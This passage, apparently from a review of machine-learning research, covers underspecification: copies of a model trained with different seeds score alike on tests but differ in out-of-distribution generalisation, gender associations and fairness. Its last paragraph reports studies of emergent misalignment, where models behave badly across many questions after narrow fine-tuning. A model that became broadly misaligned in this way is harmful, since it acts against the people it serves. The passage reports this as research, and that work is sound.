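The copies do seem to have learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that compared their weights. The relatively successful copies and the ones that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by weights with higher loss.

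D'Amour and colleagues extended this design to pretraining. They pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each network 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. The tasks included rating how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely each model's association between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. A model with a strong association might rate a sentence about a nurse as more similar to one about a woman than to one about a man.

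| Task | Range of correlations with employment statistics | Rank correlation between test accuracy and gender association (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.40) |
| Pronouns | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.28) |

The low rank correlations are weak evidence when accuracy varies little, but the wide range of gender associations doesn't depend on those correlations. Models could be accurate without strong gender associations, so such associations look like an underspecified failure rather than a structural one. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar associations, especially on the pronoun task, which would be unlikely if the differences were only measurement noise. Someone who fine-tunes one downloaded network many times therefore sees only part of the variation.

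Some sets of copies differ in accuracy even on the ordinary test. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. With test-set noise removed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the benchmark accuracy of a fine-tuned model varied between seeds by roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. When copies differ this much, a developer should first discard those that score poorly, and only the spread among the rest counts as underspecification.

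### Retraining from scratch

Pretraining a large model many times is expensive, so the newer studies use small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

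The individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from small, unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Retesting the same models on new questions would help show whether they are right.

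Larger models may differ less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predicted probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds. The models became more similar early in training, then diverged, and only the larger ones later converged again. Convergence was more reliable for common words and function words than for rare words and content words such as nouns. Rare words contribute little to the average loss, which may be one reason models with similar losses can differ in what they have learned about less common subjects.

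The training data can determine whether a pipeline is underspecified at all. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions. In "the dog will chase the cat that can swim", "will" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main one, so moving either the first or the main auxiliary to the front gives the right question. In "the dog that can swim will bark", only moving the main auxiliary works. Both rules worked for all the training and ID test sentences, but only the main-auxiliary rule worked for the OOD sentences.

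With 50 seeds, every model had 100% ID accuracy. What they did on the OOD sentences depended on a second task in the training data, which was to copy statements unchanged:

- When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "that can swim" in the second example, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule.
- When all of them had such a clause, most models learned it.
- When the data mixed the two kinds, some runs kept switching between rules during training. The runs that settled ended near either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy.

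The mixed case is a nearly pure example of underspecification. The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Training reliably settled on the correct rule when the copied statements had at least 50 different structures, but was unstable when they had 5 to 20. More varied data removed the underspecification, even though the held-out score was perfect throughout.

When runs fall into two groups, neither an average nor a single run represents them well. An average OOD accuracy of 50% may not match any trained model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in small models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers. Depending on the seed, a plot of performance against model size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise.

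Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show that differences between runs can stay hidden until fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 copies of a small Transformer on artificial statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each copy to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test used examples that mixed cities from the two groups.

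The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss explained 17% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Only 15 of the 278 runs exceeded 30% accuracy, and the tenth of runs with the lowest loss included just two of them. Many developers would not consider losses 5% apart equal, but the variation persisted when Yang and Park matched the losses as closely as they could.

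They traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor copies to imitate a good copy's internal representation raised their OOD accuracy after fine-tuning to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good copy's outputs on ordinary pretraining text made their predictions more similar to its predictions but did not help. Imitating representations also helped in two small language models trained on real text, but the sevenfold range comes only from the artificial task.

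### Behaviour the scores do not measure

A tight line relates two scores. It doesn't constrain a behaviour that affects neither of them, and further tests on the same line are little help in detecting such a behaviour. Suppose that across a set of models some behaviour, such as the strength of a gender association, is uncorrelated with ID accuracy. If a line with a given R-squared links ID and OOD accuracy, the behaviour's correlation with OOD accuracy can be at most

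√(1 − R²).

With an R-squared of 0.99, this is 0.1. The tighter the line, the less information the OOD score can add about a behaviour that the ID score doesn't predict, so a developer who cares about the behaviour has to test it directly.

A simpler reason loss can miss a behaviour is that it averages over many tokens. Suppose only one token matters in a passage of 1,000, such as the "not" in medical advice. If a model lowers the probability of that token from 99% to 1%, its average loss rises by less than 0.005. Veličković and colleagues prove a related result for copying strings of bits. If a Transformer of a common type confidently copies one endless string at every length, then for long enough inputs there are other strings that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity.

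In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study of speech recognition, the seed with the lowest error on held-out audiobooks had the highest error on volunteers' recordings. The seed also changed how unequally the system treated different speakers. Across six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points, while the usual confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The researchers also measured the gap between ethnic groups relative to the overall error rate. Adjusting for overall accuracy on the same recordings left 81% of the variance in this gap, so even a perfect prediction of OOD accuracy would have left most of it unexplained. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

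There is much less evidence about a model's values. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that behave badly on a broad range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For one such task, they varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. This is some evidence against underspecification in that case, though a few schedules may not reach every solution that fits the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets but trains each combination only once, so some of the differences it reports between models could be differences between runs.
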